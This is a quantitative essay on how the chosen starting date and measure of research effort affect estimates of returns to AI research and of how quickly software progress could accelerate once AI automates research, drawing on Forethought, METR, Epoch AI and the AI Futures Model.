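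None of this changes the 4.5 years, because the formula for the effective stock doesn't contain λ. But λ does affect how long the initial growth can last. Under balanced growth, effort has to grow at β × g_A/λ. With λ = 0.14, spending would need to grow almost fivefold a year to keep software growing at 70%. If effort is measured in researchers, with λ = 0.4, the workforce would need to grow by 75% a year. If effort grows more slowly, software progress slows from the start of the simulation.

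GATE also has a ceiling on software efficiency. The default is 10,000 times the 2025 level in the table and 100,000 times in the accompanying text. As software efficiency approaches the ceiling, its growth rate falls towards zero. The ceiling has no effect on the first day of the simulation, but the lower value halves the growth rate once efficiency has increased 100-fold.

The stock in GATE is about four times the 1.1 years in the first example. Slower software growth explains part of the difference, but the low β matters more. If β stayed at 0.32 and software improved threefold a year instead of by 70%, the stock would still be 2.8 years. The low β comes with a low λ, 0.14, at which a tenfold rise in spending increases the yearly contribution to the stock by only 38%. Research from years with much smaller budgets therefore still makes up a large part of the total.

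### What the measurements mean for the 55-year result

If research had started in 2000, effort had stayed constant, and quality were proportional to cumulative research, software would be improving by about 4% a year in 2026. The measured rates are far higher, with training efficiency doubling every three to nine months in the central estimates. These assumptions are therefore wrong for training efficiency, even if some of the measurements overstate the rate of progress several times over.

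Today's rapid progress is compatible with a long doubling time in 2080 if research effort stops growing soon, because the stock would then rise. For example, suppose the stock is 1.1 years in 2026 and effort stays constant until 2080. The stock reaches 55 years, and with r = 1.2, human researchers would need another 43 years to double software efficiency. If parity comes in 2032 instead, the same assumption gives a stock of only 7 years.

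Training efficiency is also different from what Maxwell meant by quality. In his model, an AI with twice the quality does twice as much AI research on the same hardware. Doubling training efficiency lets developers train an equally capable system with half the compute, but that system may be no better at research and may need just as much compute to run. These studies don't measure the efficiency of running a model, which determines how many copies can work on a fixed set of chips.

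Developers can use better training efficiency to build a more capable system, and Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate how much more capable. In their calibration, doubling training efficiency raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index by about 4.5 points. They also estimate that each point raises research productivity by 9%, based on two models that are 16 points apart, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. They assume almost no benefit from the earlier model and take the later model's fourfold speed-up from a survey of engineers at Anthropic, which makes both models.

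Together, these numbers imply that doubling training efficiency raises research productivity by about 47%, so productivity doubles after about 1.8 doublings of efficiency. If efficiency triples every year, that takes 13 to 14 months, which is longer than the 7.6 months efficiency takes to double but much shorter than 55 years.

The evidence for this conversion is weak. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold speed-up is very likely too high. It also applies to people working with AI, while Maxwell was describing an AI working alone. Companies may also train models to do well on tests in ways that don't help with real research. Someone could still defend a long doubling time by arguing that real research ability improves much more slowly than test scores, but they would need a measure of research ability to support it.

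### The first year of the data

Trend estimates involve another kind of starting date, which is easy to confuse with the zero point. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives doubling times for three starting years.

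| First year of data | Doubling time | Equivalent growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196.5 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 130.8 days | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 | 88.6 days | 17-fold |

A later start shortens the doubling time in both METR's fit and Maxwell's calculation, but for different reasons. In Maxwell's calculation, a later T₀ removes research from the total without changing the pace of research. METR fits a line to the logarithm of measured time horizons, and the line is steeper for later starts because horizons grew faster in the newer data. If horizons had doubled every 196.5 days throughout the period, the slope would be the same for any starting year.

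In Maxwell's model, changing the first year of the data has the opposite effect. With the zero point fixed at 2000 and constant effort, cumulative research rises from 19 years in 2019 to 26 in 2026. The doubling time calculated from those two points is 15.5 years. Starting the data in 2024 would give 17.3 years, because each new year is a smaller fraction of the total.

METR's shorter doubling times could reflect a real acceleration, but they also depend on which tasks and models are in the data. For its new estimates, METR added longer tasks and removed flawed ones. This shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165.3 to 130.8 days, with no change in the starting year. The estimate since 2019 changed only from 195.8 to 196.5 days.

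A late starting date also leaves fewer AI models from which to estimate the trend. When METR first suggested that progress had sped up in 2024, it had only six data points for the faster trend, according to the LessWrong post *METR time horizons now 10x/year*. Anyone who chooses the starting year after looking at the chart can mistake a few unusually good models for a new trend.

The newest models are the hardest to measure. METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) explains that most tasks behind its original estimates took people eight hours or less. Even the newer set has relatively few tasks that the latest models can't do. Errors in measuring these models affect a trend that starts in 2024 much more than one that starts in 2019.

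Even a perfectly measured time horizon would not give us g_A, because models also improve when companies train them with more compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite growth in training compute of four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Suppose that each year compute grows 4.5-fold and software efficiency triples, and that equal percentage gains in either have the same effect on time horizons. Software then accounts for 42% of the growth rate of time horizons. If compute stopped growing while software continued at the same pace, the doubling time would rise from 196.5 to about 466 days.

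The split may have been different recently. Epoch AI's post notes that capabilities improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which suggests that software, including better data, contributed more. The LessWrong post instead emphasises the rapid growth of reinforcement learning, in which models practise tasks and receive rewards for success. Companies can quickly increase the compute they use for it while it is a small part of their spending. Once it becomes a sizable part, which the post forecasts for 2026 or 2027, time horizons would probably grow more slowly.

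The trend since 2019 predicts a 3.6-fold increase in time horizons over one more year, while the trend since 2024 predicts a 17-fold increase. New measurements could easily distinguish between the two trends if METR had enough tasks long enough to challenge the best models.

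## How the starting date enters estimates of returns to research

To turn measured progress into a stock of research, we need a value for r, the number of times software doubles when cumulative research doubles. That definition involves a total, so it seems to require a starting date. The usual estimate avoids one by dividing the growth rate of software by the growth rate of research effort:

r = g_A/g.

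Erdil and colleagues call this the naive method and consider it suitable for back-of-the-envelope calculations.

Small errors in r matter most when it is close to 1. If AI systems do all the research on a fixed amount of hardware, research effort is proportional to the software level A, and the Jones law becomes

g_A = constant × A^(λ−β).

Progress then speeds up as software improves if r is above 1, meaning λ is larger than β, and slows down if r is below 1.

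### Why the ratio needs no date

Under balanced growth, A^β and I^λ grow at the same rate, so βg_A = λg, where g_A and g are the growth rates of A and I. Rearranging gives λ/β = g_A/g, and the starting date does not appear in this formula.

When λ = 1 and effort has grown at rate g for a very long time, dividing software growth by the growth of the research stock gives the same estimate of r as dividing it by the growth of effort. Software grows at r × I/R, where I/R is the growth rate of the stock, and under these conditions the stock also grows at g.

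If the count should begin recently, the stock is smaller and grows faster than effort does. The growing-effort formula then gives

r = (g_A/g)(1 − 1/M),

where M is the number of times effort has multiplied since T₀. If effort has only doubled since then, the true r is half the ratio. If it has grown tenfold, the true r is 10% lower than the ratio.

When λ is below 1, M^λ replaces M, and the error lasts longer. At λ = 0.4, the true r is still 40% below the ratio after effort has grown tenfold. This agrees with a more general result from Erdil and colleagues that, if effort rises continuously, dividing average growth rates works well when λ is large, even if neither series is exponential, but can give misleading estimates when λ is small.

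### One record of progress, several values of r

Suppose that software improves fourfold between 2018 and 2024, λ is 1, and effort grows at a continuous rate of 20% a year. Software doubles twice in that period, and we need to know how many times cumulative research doubles.

The research done between 2018 and 2024 equals 11.6 years of work at the 2018 level. If the count begins in 2012, the stock in 2018 was 3.5 years of work at that level and rose to 15.1 by 2024, which is 2.11 doublings, so r = 2/2.11 = 0.95. If the count begins in 1956, the stock rose from 5.0 to 16.6 years, which is 1.73 doublings, so r = 1.16.

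Changing the starting date alone can therefore move r from below 1 to above it. Counting from 2012 implies that progress would slow down once AI does the research, while counting from 1956 implies that it would speed up. r equals 1 for a starting date in the middle of 2010. r also depends on what "20% a year" means. If effort rises by 20% over each year, which is a continuous rate of 18%, r becomes 1.00 counting from 2012 and 1.27 counting from 1956.

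The effect of the date depends on how fast effort grows. The table keeps the fourfold gain and changes only the growth of effort.

| Continuous growth of effort (g) | r, counting from 2012 | r, counting from 1956 | g_A/g |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 15 | no answer |
| 5% | 1.6 | 4.4 | 4.6 |
| 20% | 0.95 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 69% (doubling every year) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The ratio matches the 1956 count when effort has grown many times over since 1956. In the top row, effort is constant, so the ratio's denominator is zero and the ratio is undefined.

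When we fit r to a record of progress, a later starting date makes the stock smaller, which shortens the next doubling, but it also lowers r, which lengthens it. If effort stays at its 2024 level in the 20% example, the next doubling takes 4.9 years with a 2012 starting date and 4.1 years with a 1956 starting date. Maxwell's calculation fixed r at 1, so a later date could only shorten his doubling time.

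We can avoid guessing the date if we have an earlier measurement of software. Erdil and colleagues compare levels at a reference time t₀ and two later times, t₁ and t₂. With λ = 1, the integrated law gives

((A₂/A₀)^β − 1) / ((A₁/A₀)^β − 1) = (research from t₀ to t₂) / (research from t₀ to t₁).

In the illustration, t₀ is 2012, t₁ is 2018 and t₂ is 2024. The right side is 15.1/3.5, or 4.32, and r depends on how much software had improved by 2018.

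| Software gain from 2012 to 2018 | Gain from 2018 to 2024 | r |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 4-fold | 2.1 |
| 4-fold | 4-fold | 1.16 |
| 10-fold | 4-fold | 1.00 |
| 100-fold | 4-fold | 0.95 |

If software made steady fourfold gains, the estimate of r equals the growth ratio. If the early gain was very large, software was close to zero in 2012, so the estimate approaches the one from a count that begins in 2012. If software progress sped up instead, r is higher than the estimate from either starting date.

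This method requires a known value of λ. To estimate λ as well, researchers need at least four measurements of A, and more if the data are noisy. For most kinds of AI software, they have only an average growth rate.

### Chess and the no-effect test

Computer chess is an exception. Erdil and colleagues had 255 measurements of software efficiency for the program Stockfish. They measured effort by the number of tests completed each day on Fishtest, a shared platform where developers try out proposed changes. They fitted a version of the Jones law that allows for random jumps, because Stockfish improved suddenly in 2020 when developers added a small neural network to evaluate positions.

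The estimate of r was 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, so the data are compatible with values on both sides of 1. The estimate of λ was 0.39. Dividing the growth rate of efficiency (55% a year) by that of tests (23% a year) gives 2.4, almost three times the fitted value of r. A forecaster using this ratio would have been confident that r was above 1.

A useful measure of effort should explain progress better than assuming that effort has no effect (λ = 0). Erdil and colleagues say that often no measure does, though they do not count how often. They report this comparison for two datasets, including chess, where the measure of effort did explain progress better (p = 0.004). When they fitted both models to the first 80% of the chess data, the remaining 20% was about 16 times more probable under the model that included effort. They still call this weak evidence, partly because developers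 may run more tests when the work already looks promising.

The measure failed for US productivity from 1948 to 2014. Research effort is measured here as spending on intellectual property divided by an estimate of researchers' wages. A model in which research has no effect fits the data almost as well (p = 0.13), and 6 of 100 refits to resampled data implied that more research slowed progress. Dividing the growth rates gives r = 1.41/5.15, or 0.27, close to the fitted value of about 0.25. But both numbers assume that research drove productivity growth, and the data provide little evidence that it did.

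### Four fields with one growth rate each

Erdil and colleagues also estimated r for four other kinds of software. For each, they had only one average growth rate for efficiency. They measured effort by counting the people who wrote relevant papers listed in OpenAlex, a database of academic publications.

A single growth rate can't determine the law's parameters, so they used Bayesian inference. They started with a wide prior that gave r a 90% chance of lying between 0.027 and 37.5, then narrowed it with the data.

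| Field | Period | Efficiency doubles every | Median r (90% interval) | g_A/g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.4 (0.8 to 2.4) | 1.45 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.6 (0.5 to 3.7) | 1.66 |
| SAT solvers | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 3.5 (1.3 to 6.9) | 4.17 |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.1 (0.2 to 3.1) | 1.51 |

SAT solvers look for a way to satisfy a set of logical conditions, and linear programming finds the best choice under linear constraints. Every median estimate is above 1, but SAT solvers are the only case where the whole interval is above 1. They also have the weakest measurement of progress. Their two-year doubling time is based on the usual two-year figure for Moore's law and a paper's statement that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware.

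Dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the last column of the table gives the growth rate of effort. In computer vision, the number of authors must have grown at about 64% a year, or almost 600-fold over the decade. With growth that fast, research before 2012 makes almost no difference to r.

In linear programming, the number of authors grew by only about 7% a year, or roughly fourfold over the period. If cumulative research should be counted from 1998, the true r at the end of the period is about a quarter below the ratio. If it should be counted from 1947, when George Dantzig devised the standard method for solving these problems, the difference is less than 1%, assuming the number of authors grew at the same rate from then on.

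The estimates for different fields also measure different kinds of efficiency. Epoch AI points out that the vision estimate is for training compute, while the reinforcement learning estimate is for the amount of experience a system needs. The threshold at r = 1 strictly applies to the compute needed to run AI researchers, which neither estimate measures. Epoch AI gives more weight to the chess estimate because the data are better, but chess engines have little in common with language models, so it's hard to say which estimate is the better guide.

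### Who counts as a researcher?

The growth ratio doesn't include a starting date, but it requires deciding whose work to count. Erdil and colleagues say one could argue for counting only people who work on the leading chess engines, or everyone in the world who works on game-playing programs. In a new field, the narrow count often grows much faster because it starts from a lower base.

Choosing a narrow count is similar to choosing a late starting date. Suppose that 1,000 people have worked on a problem since 2000, and that in 2018 they all adopt a new method and a new name for their field. A count of people using the new name begins in 2018, so it is identical to the full count with T₀ moved to 2018.

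If software improves fourfold between 2019 and 2024, the narrow stock rises from one year of effort to six, and r is 0.8. The full stock rises from 19 years to 24, and r is 5.9. If researchers adopt the new name gradually, the narrow count also shows effort growing, even though nobody has joined the field.

The vision estimate has this problem because its count includes only papers that OpenAlex labels as both computer vision and deep learning. Deep learning was a small field in 2012, and many of its later authors had probably worked on vision before. If their earlier work helped, effort grew more slowly than the count did, and r is higher than 1.4.

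For language models, the choice can change r tenfold. The table assumes that software efficiency triples every year and divides its growth rate by some of the estimates of staff growth given earlier.

| Whose growth we use | Growth per year | g_A/g |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (Epoch AI's count) | 3-fold | 1.0 |
| OpenAI (Heninger's count) | 2-fold | 1.6 |
| Google DeepMind (Heninger's count) | 1.4-fold | 3.3 |
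| The whole field (Davidson's 2021 estimate) | 11% | 10.5 |

The company figures are too low if companies rely on outside research, and the bottom figure is too high if most of the field contributes nothing to leading systems. A better count would weight people by how much they contribute, but nobody has measured those weights.

We also can't easily use the data to choose a measure of research. In principle, the right measure is the one that best explains the history of A. But when no measure explains that history better than the no-effect assumption, we can't use it to choose between them.

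### Forethought's route from 1.4 to 1.2

In March 2025, Forethought defined r in terms of cumulative research. It argued in an appendix that if the difficulty of problems varies over many orders of magnitude, each doubling of cumulative research should solve roughly the same number of them. If each solution also improves software by the same percentage, each doubling of research produces a fixed number of doublings in software. Forethought also cited Wright's law in manufacturing, but conceded that the pattern could be an artefact.

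The definition of r requires a starting date for cumulative research, but the estimates come from growth rates, so they assume that cumulative research has grown as fast as research effort. For algorithms in general, Forethought divided a typical efficiency gain of 28% a year by 7%, the growth rate of American programming jobs and computer science degrees, which gives r = 4. Counting research only from 1970 would lower r by just 4% to 8%. It is much less certain which people to count, since most programmers don't develop new algorithms.

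Forethought then accounted for improvements that measures of training efficiency miss, such as post-training and new capabilities, which gave a best guess of 1 to 4. It lowered this to between 0.5 and 2 for a period when hardware stays fixed.

A follow-up in August 2025, Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, set out each adjustment, starting from the vision estimate of 1.4.

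| Adjustment | Effect | r afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| More efficient training also makes AI more capable | × 2 | 2.8 |
| Post-training brings further gains | × 1.45 | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | × 0.75 | 3 |
| Researchers can no longer look for algorithms that work at new scales | × 9/16 | 1.7 |
| Improvements become harder to find by 2030 | − 0.5 | 1.2 |

The first adjustment is needed because Forethought defines a doubling of software differently, as an improvement as useful as running twice as many copies of the AI. Small machine-learning experiments suggest that doubling training efficiency is worth about 1.7 such doublings, and studies of human productivity suggest 2.5. The paper uses 2.

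The factor of 9/16 is the ratio of two estimates of how long efficiency in image recognition took to double. Epoch AI estimated 9 months, and an OpenAI study that held the level of performance fixed estimated 16 months. Forethought attributes the difference to the growing scale of hardware, which gave researchers new, easy improvements to find.

The last adjustment assumes that AI software in 2025 could still improve by about ten orders of magnitude, and that r falls steadily to zero over that range. Three orders of magnitude of improvement by 2030 would then reduce r by about 0.5.

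Forethought gives r a log-uniform distribution from 0.4 to 3.6, a factor of three on either side of the median of 1.2, which puts about 58% of the probability above 1. The adjustments nearly cancel, but each is large and rests on little evidence. Without the first, for example, the estimate would be about 0.6. The paper acknowledges that much of this is guesswork and attributes most of its remaining uncertainty to the parameter values.

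As a check, Forethought also estimated r using only improvements in the compute needed to run AI. Better training efficiency produces smaller gains in running efficiency, which lowers the estimate from 1.4 to about 1. Including other techniques, such as distillation and storing numbers less precisely, raises it to between 1 and 2. This method avoids converting capabilities into copies, but it uses the same count of vision researchers.

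### Compute, spillovers and experiments

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill accept that r could be above 1, but they argue that the data behind these estimates are too poor to tell. When they counted papers on language models, their central estimate of r was higher than for computer vision or reinforcement learning. However, such a count leaves out ideas from other fields. For example, the transformer uses connections that let information skip layers, an idea that came largely from computer vision. Adding all vision papers would not solve the problem, because many have nothing to do with language models.

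They also tried measuring effort at OpenAI from late 2022 to 2025, using continuous growth rates of 0.85 a year for staff and 1.3 for compute spending. They gave compute a weight of about two-thirds, roughly its share of research costs, so total effort grew at 1.15 a year. With software growing at 1.1, r is about 0.96, close to Cunningham and colleagues' 2026 value of 1.

The OpenAI estimate leaves out academic research, which has probably grown more slowly. Including it would lower the estimated growth of research effort and raise r. The estimate also assumes balanced growth, although the data cover only about three years of a boom. As in the earlier trend-break example, research from before the boom may still be a sizeable part of the research stock.

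Suppose that relevant effort grew at 11% a year before the boom and at OpenAI's rate for the three years since. The full stock of research is then equal to 1.14 years of effort at the present level, and r is 1.26. Counting only research since the start of the boom reduces the stock to 0.84 years and r to 0.93, so the starting date again determines whether the estimate is above or below 1.

Measurements of software progress are no better. Researchers usually have only an average rate and assume it was constant, but the first reasoning models may have sped progress up. The Jones law could also be wrong for this purpose, because economists developed it for economies in which research grows by a few percent a year, while automation could increase research effort by orders of magnitude within a few years. The law sets no limit on how much research people or AI systems can do in parallel, so it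 implies that enough researchers could make years of progress in minutes, even though they would have to wait for experiments to finish.

Compute is the largest source of disagreement. If compute accounts for two-thirds of research input and stops growing, AI researchers contribute through the remaining third. Under a standard formula for combining the two inputs, the value to compare with 1 is then r/3. Ho and Whitfill find that dividing by three puts all their estimates below 1. Forethought reduces r by only a quarter to account for fixed compute. If it divided by three at that step instead, its series of adjustments would end at about 0.5.

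Forethought argues for the smaller reduction on the grounds that the most important experiments use about as much compute as training a leading model. That requirement has risen along with total compute, so researchers have not been able to run more of these experiments, yet software has kept improving. Forethought adds that better software reduces the compute needed for an experiment of a given size, and that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. The GPT-4 result shows that researchers can use small experiments to predict how a known design will perform at a larger scale, but it is weaker evidence that they can use them to identify which new designs will work at that scale.

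Ho and Whitfill propose experiments to test such questions. One could give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets to see how much the budget affects the improvements they find. Others could test whether algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones, or measure how much software progress comes from better data. The most informative tests would need as much compute as training a leading model, which few organisations can afford.

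One reader doubted that experiments would add much to existing machine-learning research. He suggested studying what keeps AI from doing real research tasks, such as its need for large amounts of data and its difficulty in learning continuously. That could help predict when AI will be able to do the research, but we would still need r to predict whether progress will then speed up. Assigning compute budgets at random would help us estimate r because researchers' past success would no longer influence how much compute they receive. That influence is one of the problems with the chess data.

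## When AI does the research: the starting point and later doublings

The formula for the time to the next doubling, (R/I)(2^(1/r) − 1), assumes that people do the research at constant effort. If AI systems do it instead, better software means more research, so each doubling changes how long the next one takes. Maxwell's example includes this feedback for r = 1, and the same calculation works for any r.

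### The first doubling and the ones after it

Suppose, as Maxwell did, that hardware stays fixed after parity and the AI works alone. Its research effort is proportional to the software level, and λ = 1. Let R be cumulative research at parity, I the yearly research effort at parity, and a the software level divided by its level at parity.

Software grows at r times yearly effort divided by cumulative research. When software reaches a, effort has risen to a × I, and cumulative research has risen to a^(1/r) × R, because A is proportional to R^r. The growth rate is therefore

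(1/a)(da/dt) = r(I/R)a^(1 − 1/r).

To find the time the first doubling takes, we integrate from a = 1 to a = 2:

first doubling = (R/(rI)) ∫₁² a^(1/r − 2) da = (R/I)(1 − 2^(−(r−1)/r))/(r − 1).

At r = 1 the last expression becomes 0/0, but its limit is (R/I) ln 2, which is Maxwell's formula. Each time software doubles, the growth rate changes by a factor of 2^(1 − 1/r), so

each doubling time ÷ the one before = 2^(1/r − 1).

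The table uses Maxwell's stock of 80 years, the 20 years that accumulate when effort grows at 5% a year for a long time, and the 1.1 years implied by measured progress.

| Returns to research (r) | Each doubling compared with the last | First doubling, R/I = 80 | R/I = 20 | R/I = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 times as long | 92 years | 23 years | 1.3 years |
| 1 | the same | 55.5 years | 13.9 years | 0.76 years |
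| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | 43.6 years | 10.9 years | 0.6 years |

R/I multiplies the whole first formula and does not appear in the second. For a given r, an earlier starting date therefore lengthens every doubling by the same percentage, and only r determines whether the doublings get shorter. In the earlier example, a 1956 start made the next doubling 55% longer than a 2000 start did, and it also makes the tenth doubling 55% longer.

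When r is above 1, infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time of (R/I)/(r − 1). With r = 1.2, that is 400 years for Maxwell's stock and 5.5 years for a stock of 1.1 years. Both are intelligence explosions in the mathematical sense, but only the second would finish within the lifetimes of people alive at parity.

Slowing progress can also outpace accelerating progress for a long time. With r = 0.7 and a stock of 1.1 years, each of the first nine doublings is shorter than the corresponding doubling with r = 1.2 and a stock of 80 years. Those nine doublings, a 512-fold gain, take 49 years in the slowing case and about 260 years in the accelerating case.

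The effects of the starting date and r are harder to separate when r is estimated from a record of past progress, because the starting date then also affects that estimate.

### Taking the scale from the present pace

Recent models avoid having to choose a starting date by beginning with the speed of software progress. If software efficiency triples every year, the effective stock is r/1.10 years. Putting this into the first-doubling formula gives 8.8 months for r = 0.7 and 7.2 months for r = 1.2. Uncertainty about r hardly affects the first doubling, because a higher r also implies a larger stock.

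For example, METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by Thomas Kwa, uses the Jones law and assumes that software was improving fivefold a year in January 2026. Kwa tried values of β from 0.3 to 1. Over that range, the effective stock, 1/(β × ln 5), falls from 2.1 years of research at the January 2026 rate to 0.6.

The AI Futures Model (*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, 2025) also uses the Jones law for software. It takes the growth rate of software efficiency in 2024 as an input. As in GATE, this rate and β determine the effective stock.

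The measured pace of progress isn't enough to set the timescale if AI researchers are much more numerous or faster than the people they replace. The pace doesn't jump at Maxwell's parity, but a company that automates its research might have far more labour on the first day than its human staff provided.

### A speed-up on the first day

Forethought's August 2025 paper models such a jump by assuming that a company replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. This multiplies research labour by 900, but progress speeds up by much less because the copies duplicate some work and share a fixed supply of compute for experiments.

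Forethought used several methods to estimate the speed-up. Five AI researchers' estimates for AI progress as a whole ranged from 2-fold to 20-fold, with a geometric mean of 5. Software accounts for half of that progress in Forethought's model, so Forethought doubles the mean to get 10-fold for software alone. In a simple economic calculation, thinking 30 times as fast multiplies the pace by 30^0.5, or 5.5, and having 30 times as many researchers multiplies it by 30^0.3, or 2.8, which together give 15-fold.

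The paper settles on a range of 2 to 32, with a median of 8. One reason for caution is that weaker AI systems would already have found many of the easy improvements. The top of the range is 16 times the bottom, whereas varying the starting date between 1943 and 2012 changed Maxwell's constant-effort result only twofold.

Forethought then divides the recent doubling time of software by the speed-up. To estimate the recent doubling time, it starts from Epoch AI's eight or nine months for training efficiency, shortens this to six months to include post-training, and halves that to three months to count gains in capability, as in its estimate of r. With the median speed-up, the first doubling takes about 11 days.

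Doubling the speed-up makes the whole explosion happen twice as fast, as the paper points out, but changes nothing else. Forethought calculates each doubling time as ln 2 divided by the growth rate at the start of that doubling. This ignores any change in the growth rate during the doubling, but at Forethought's median values the difference is less than 2%.

### How much progress fits into a year

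For later doublings, Forethought adds a parameter p, the number of times the pace of research doubles when the amount of parallel labour doubles. The ratio of each doubling time to the previous one is then 2^(p(1/r − 1)), which matches the earlier formula when p = 1. The median p is 0.3. With r = 1.2, this means each doubling takes 0.97 times as long as the last, instead of 0.89. Even with r = 2.5, software has to double about five times before the pace of progress doubles.

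The simulations also include a ceiling on software, 6 to 16 orders of magnitude above the starting level, and r falls steadily to zero as software approaches it. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 after a sixth of the doublings, so in the median case progress accelerates only for about the first two orders of magnitude. The table gives the probability of compressing various amounts of progress into a short period.

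| AI progress at the recent pace | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

Three years of progress from software and compute combined is roughly the gap between GPT-2 and GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT. Compute is constant in the simulations, so software has to advance by six years' worth to produce the same amount of progress.

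Most of this compression comes from the initial speed-up. If software progress becomes eight times faster and stays at that pace, one year already brings four years of overall progress. Fitting ten years of progress into one depends more on acceleration, and also requires software to be far from its limit.

Forethought tried two variants. In one, developers have to use some of the software gains to shorten their training runs as progress speeds up, and the results hardly change. In the other, the speed-up builds over five years instead of arriving at once, and the probability of ten years of progress in one year surprisingly rises to 32%. This variant starts with less advanced software, so Forethought gave it a median r of 1.7 and a more distant ceiling, and it attributes the higher probability to those choices.

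Forethought is less confident in its estimate of the distance to the ceiling than in any other parameter. The estimate includes guesses such as a 3- to 100-fold gain from escaping the physical constraints on brains.

### Research taste

The AI Futures Model treats coding separately from research taste, which is skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. Its developers expect better coding to matter less and less after full automation, because compute limits how many experiments a company can run. Better taste still helps, since it gets more out of each experiment.

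Whether progress would accelerate from improvements in taste alone depends on how many times taste doubles when software doubles. That number divided by β replaces r in the ratio 2^(1/r − 1), and the doublings are now doublings of research speed.

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* reports that, with the parameter values of Eli Lifland, one of the developers, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last in the median case, which corresponds to an r of about 0.8. The doublings get shorter in 38% of simulations, whereas Forethought's distribution for r gives this outcome a probability of about 58%. Forethought bases its estimate on the efficiency of algorithms, while the AI Futures estimate is based on how quickly AI systems have moved through the range of human ability on various measures. Neither kind of evidence measures research taste directly.

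In the AI Futures Model, takeoff can still be fast without this kind of acceleration, because the model lets compute grow. With Lifland's parameter values, it gives a 26% chance of going from fully automated coding to superintelligence within a year, and 43% within three years. After allowing for factors outside the model, such as AI improving hardware, he raised these to 30% and 60%.

The developers also corrected a mistake in the model behind *AI 2027*, a scenario they published in April 2025. In the old model, if AI permanently doubled the speed of research, the growth rate of software also doubled permanently. This is equivalent to setting β to zero, which makes software exponential in cumulative research.

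With a positive β, permanently doubling research effort doubles the growth rate of software at first, but the rate then falls back as improvements become harder to find. If effort was already doubling every year, the boost eventually puts software just one year ahead of where it would have been. This correction and lower estimates of how much AI helps before coding is fully automated made the forecast date for automated coding about two years later.

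### Fifteen per cent a point

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether today's feedback is strong enough for progress to accelerate with staff and compute held constant. Let q be the number of times research effort doubles when software doubles. So far q has been 1, because the AI did all the research and its effort was proportional to A. With human researchers still doing much of the work, q can be lower. The two formulas become

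first doubling = (R/I)(2^(1/r − q) − 1)/(1 − qr)

each doubling time ÷ the one before = 2^(1/r − q).

Progress accelerates when qr is above 1. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each doubling of software adds 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is equivalent to 6.5 points per 2.7-fold (e-fold) gain. If each point raises research effort by a fraction x, then q is 6.5x. They use r = 1, so progress accelerates only if x is above 1/6.5, or about 15%.

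Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8 differ by one point, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research 15% more productive. The earlier estimate of the actual gain is 9% per point, which makes q about 0.56.

If software now triples every year and staff and compute suddenly stopped growing, the next three doublings would take about 9, 12 and 16 months, each 35% longer than the one before. This is still rapid progress by most standards, and being below the threshold doesn't imply a soft takeoff. The condition qr > 1 doesn't determine how long a doubling takes, because it doesn't include R/I.

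It also does not rule out acceleration in practice, since staff and compute are growing. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for running coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues left this growth out of their calibration because they lacked spending data. Including it would raise the growth rate of effort, which would lower r and raise the threshold.

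The 9% is also an average, based on a fourfold speed-up over 16 points. If the whole fourfold gain came from the last nine points, each of those would have raised productivity by about 15%, which is already at the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect per point has been increasing, so the most recent points probably contributed more than the average.

Other evidence suggests 9% is too high. In a METR survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite, technical workers reported gains of 1.4- to 2-fold, which would be 2% to 4% per point over the same 16 points. A speed-up in people's tasks also overstates the gain in research output, because labour is only one input.

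The result also depends on r. The threshold would be 13% a point if r were 1.2, and would fall to the estimated 9% if r were about 1.8. Earlier estimates of r ranged from 1.0 to 10.5 depending on which researchers were counted, so the calibration can't show whether AI progress has crossed the threshold. In a note for METR, Cunningham and Whitfill call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

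Any acceleration might also be temporary, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. In one version of their model, AI helps with some parts of training and not others. Suppose two parts use equal amounts of compute and AI cuts the compute needed for one of them by a factor of 1,000. Total compute falls by only about half, and further gains in that part barely reduce it. A low limit on how far some techniques can improve, such as making fuller use of a chip, has the same effect.

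### Experiments need compute

Whitfill and Wu object that researchers have to test ideas, and tests use chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to final training runs, which illustrates how heavily companies rely on experiments. If the number of chips stops growing at parity, each AI researcher has a smaller share of them as software improves.

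The Cobb–Douglas formula is the simplest way to include both labour and compute. It sets research effort to L^α × C^(1−α), where L is labour, C is compute for experiments and α is the weight of labour. If C is fixed and L grows in proportion to the software level A, effort grows as A^α, so the exponent q equals α. Progress accelerates only if αr is above 1. The table assumes r = 1.2 for labour and compute together and a research stock of 1.1 years.

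| Weight of labour (α) | First doubling | Each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (compute doesn't matter) | 7.2 months | 0.89 times as long | 3.8 years |
| 1/2 | 8.6 months | 1.26 times | 25 years |
| 1/3 | 9.1 months | 1.41 times | 57 years |
| 0 (only compute matters) | 10.3 months | 1.78 times | 354 years |

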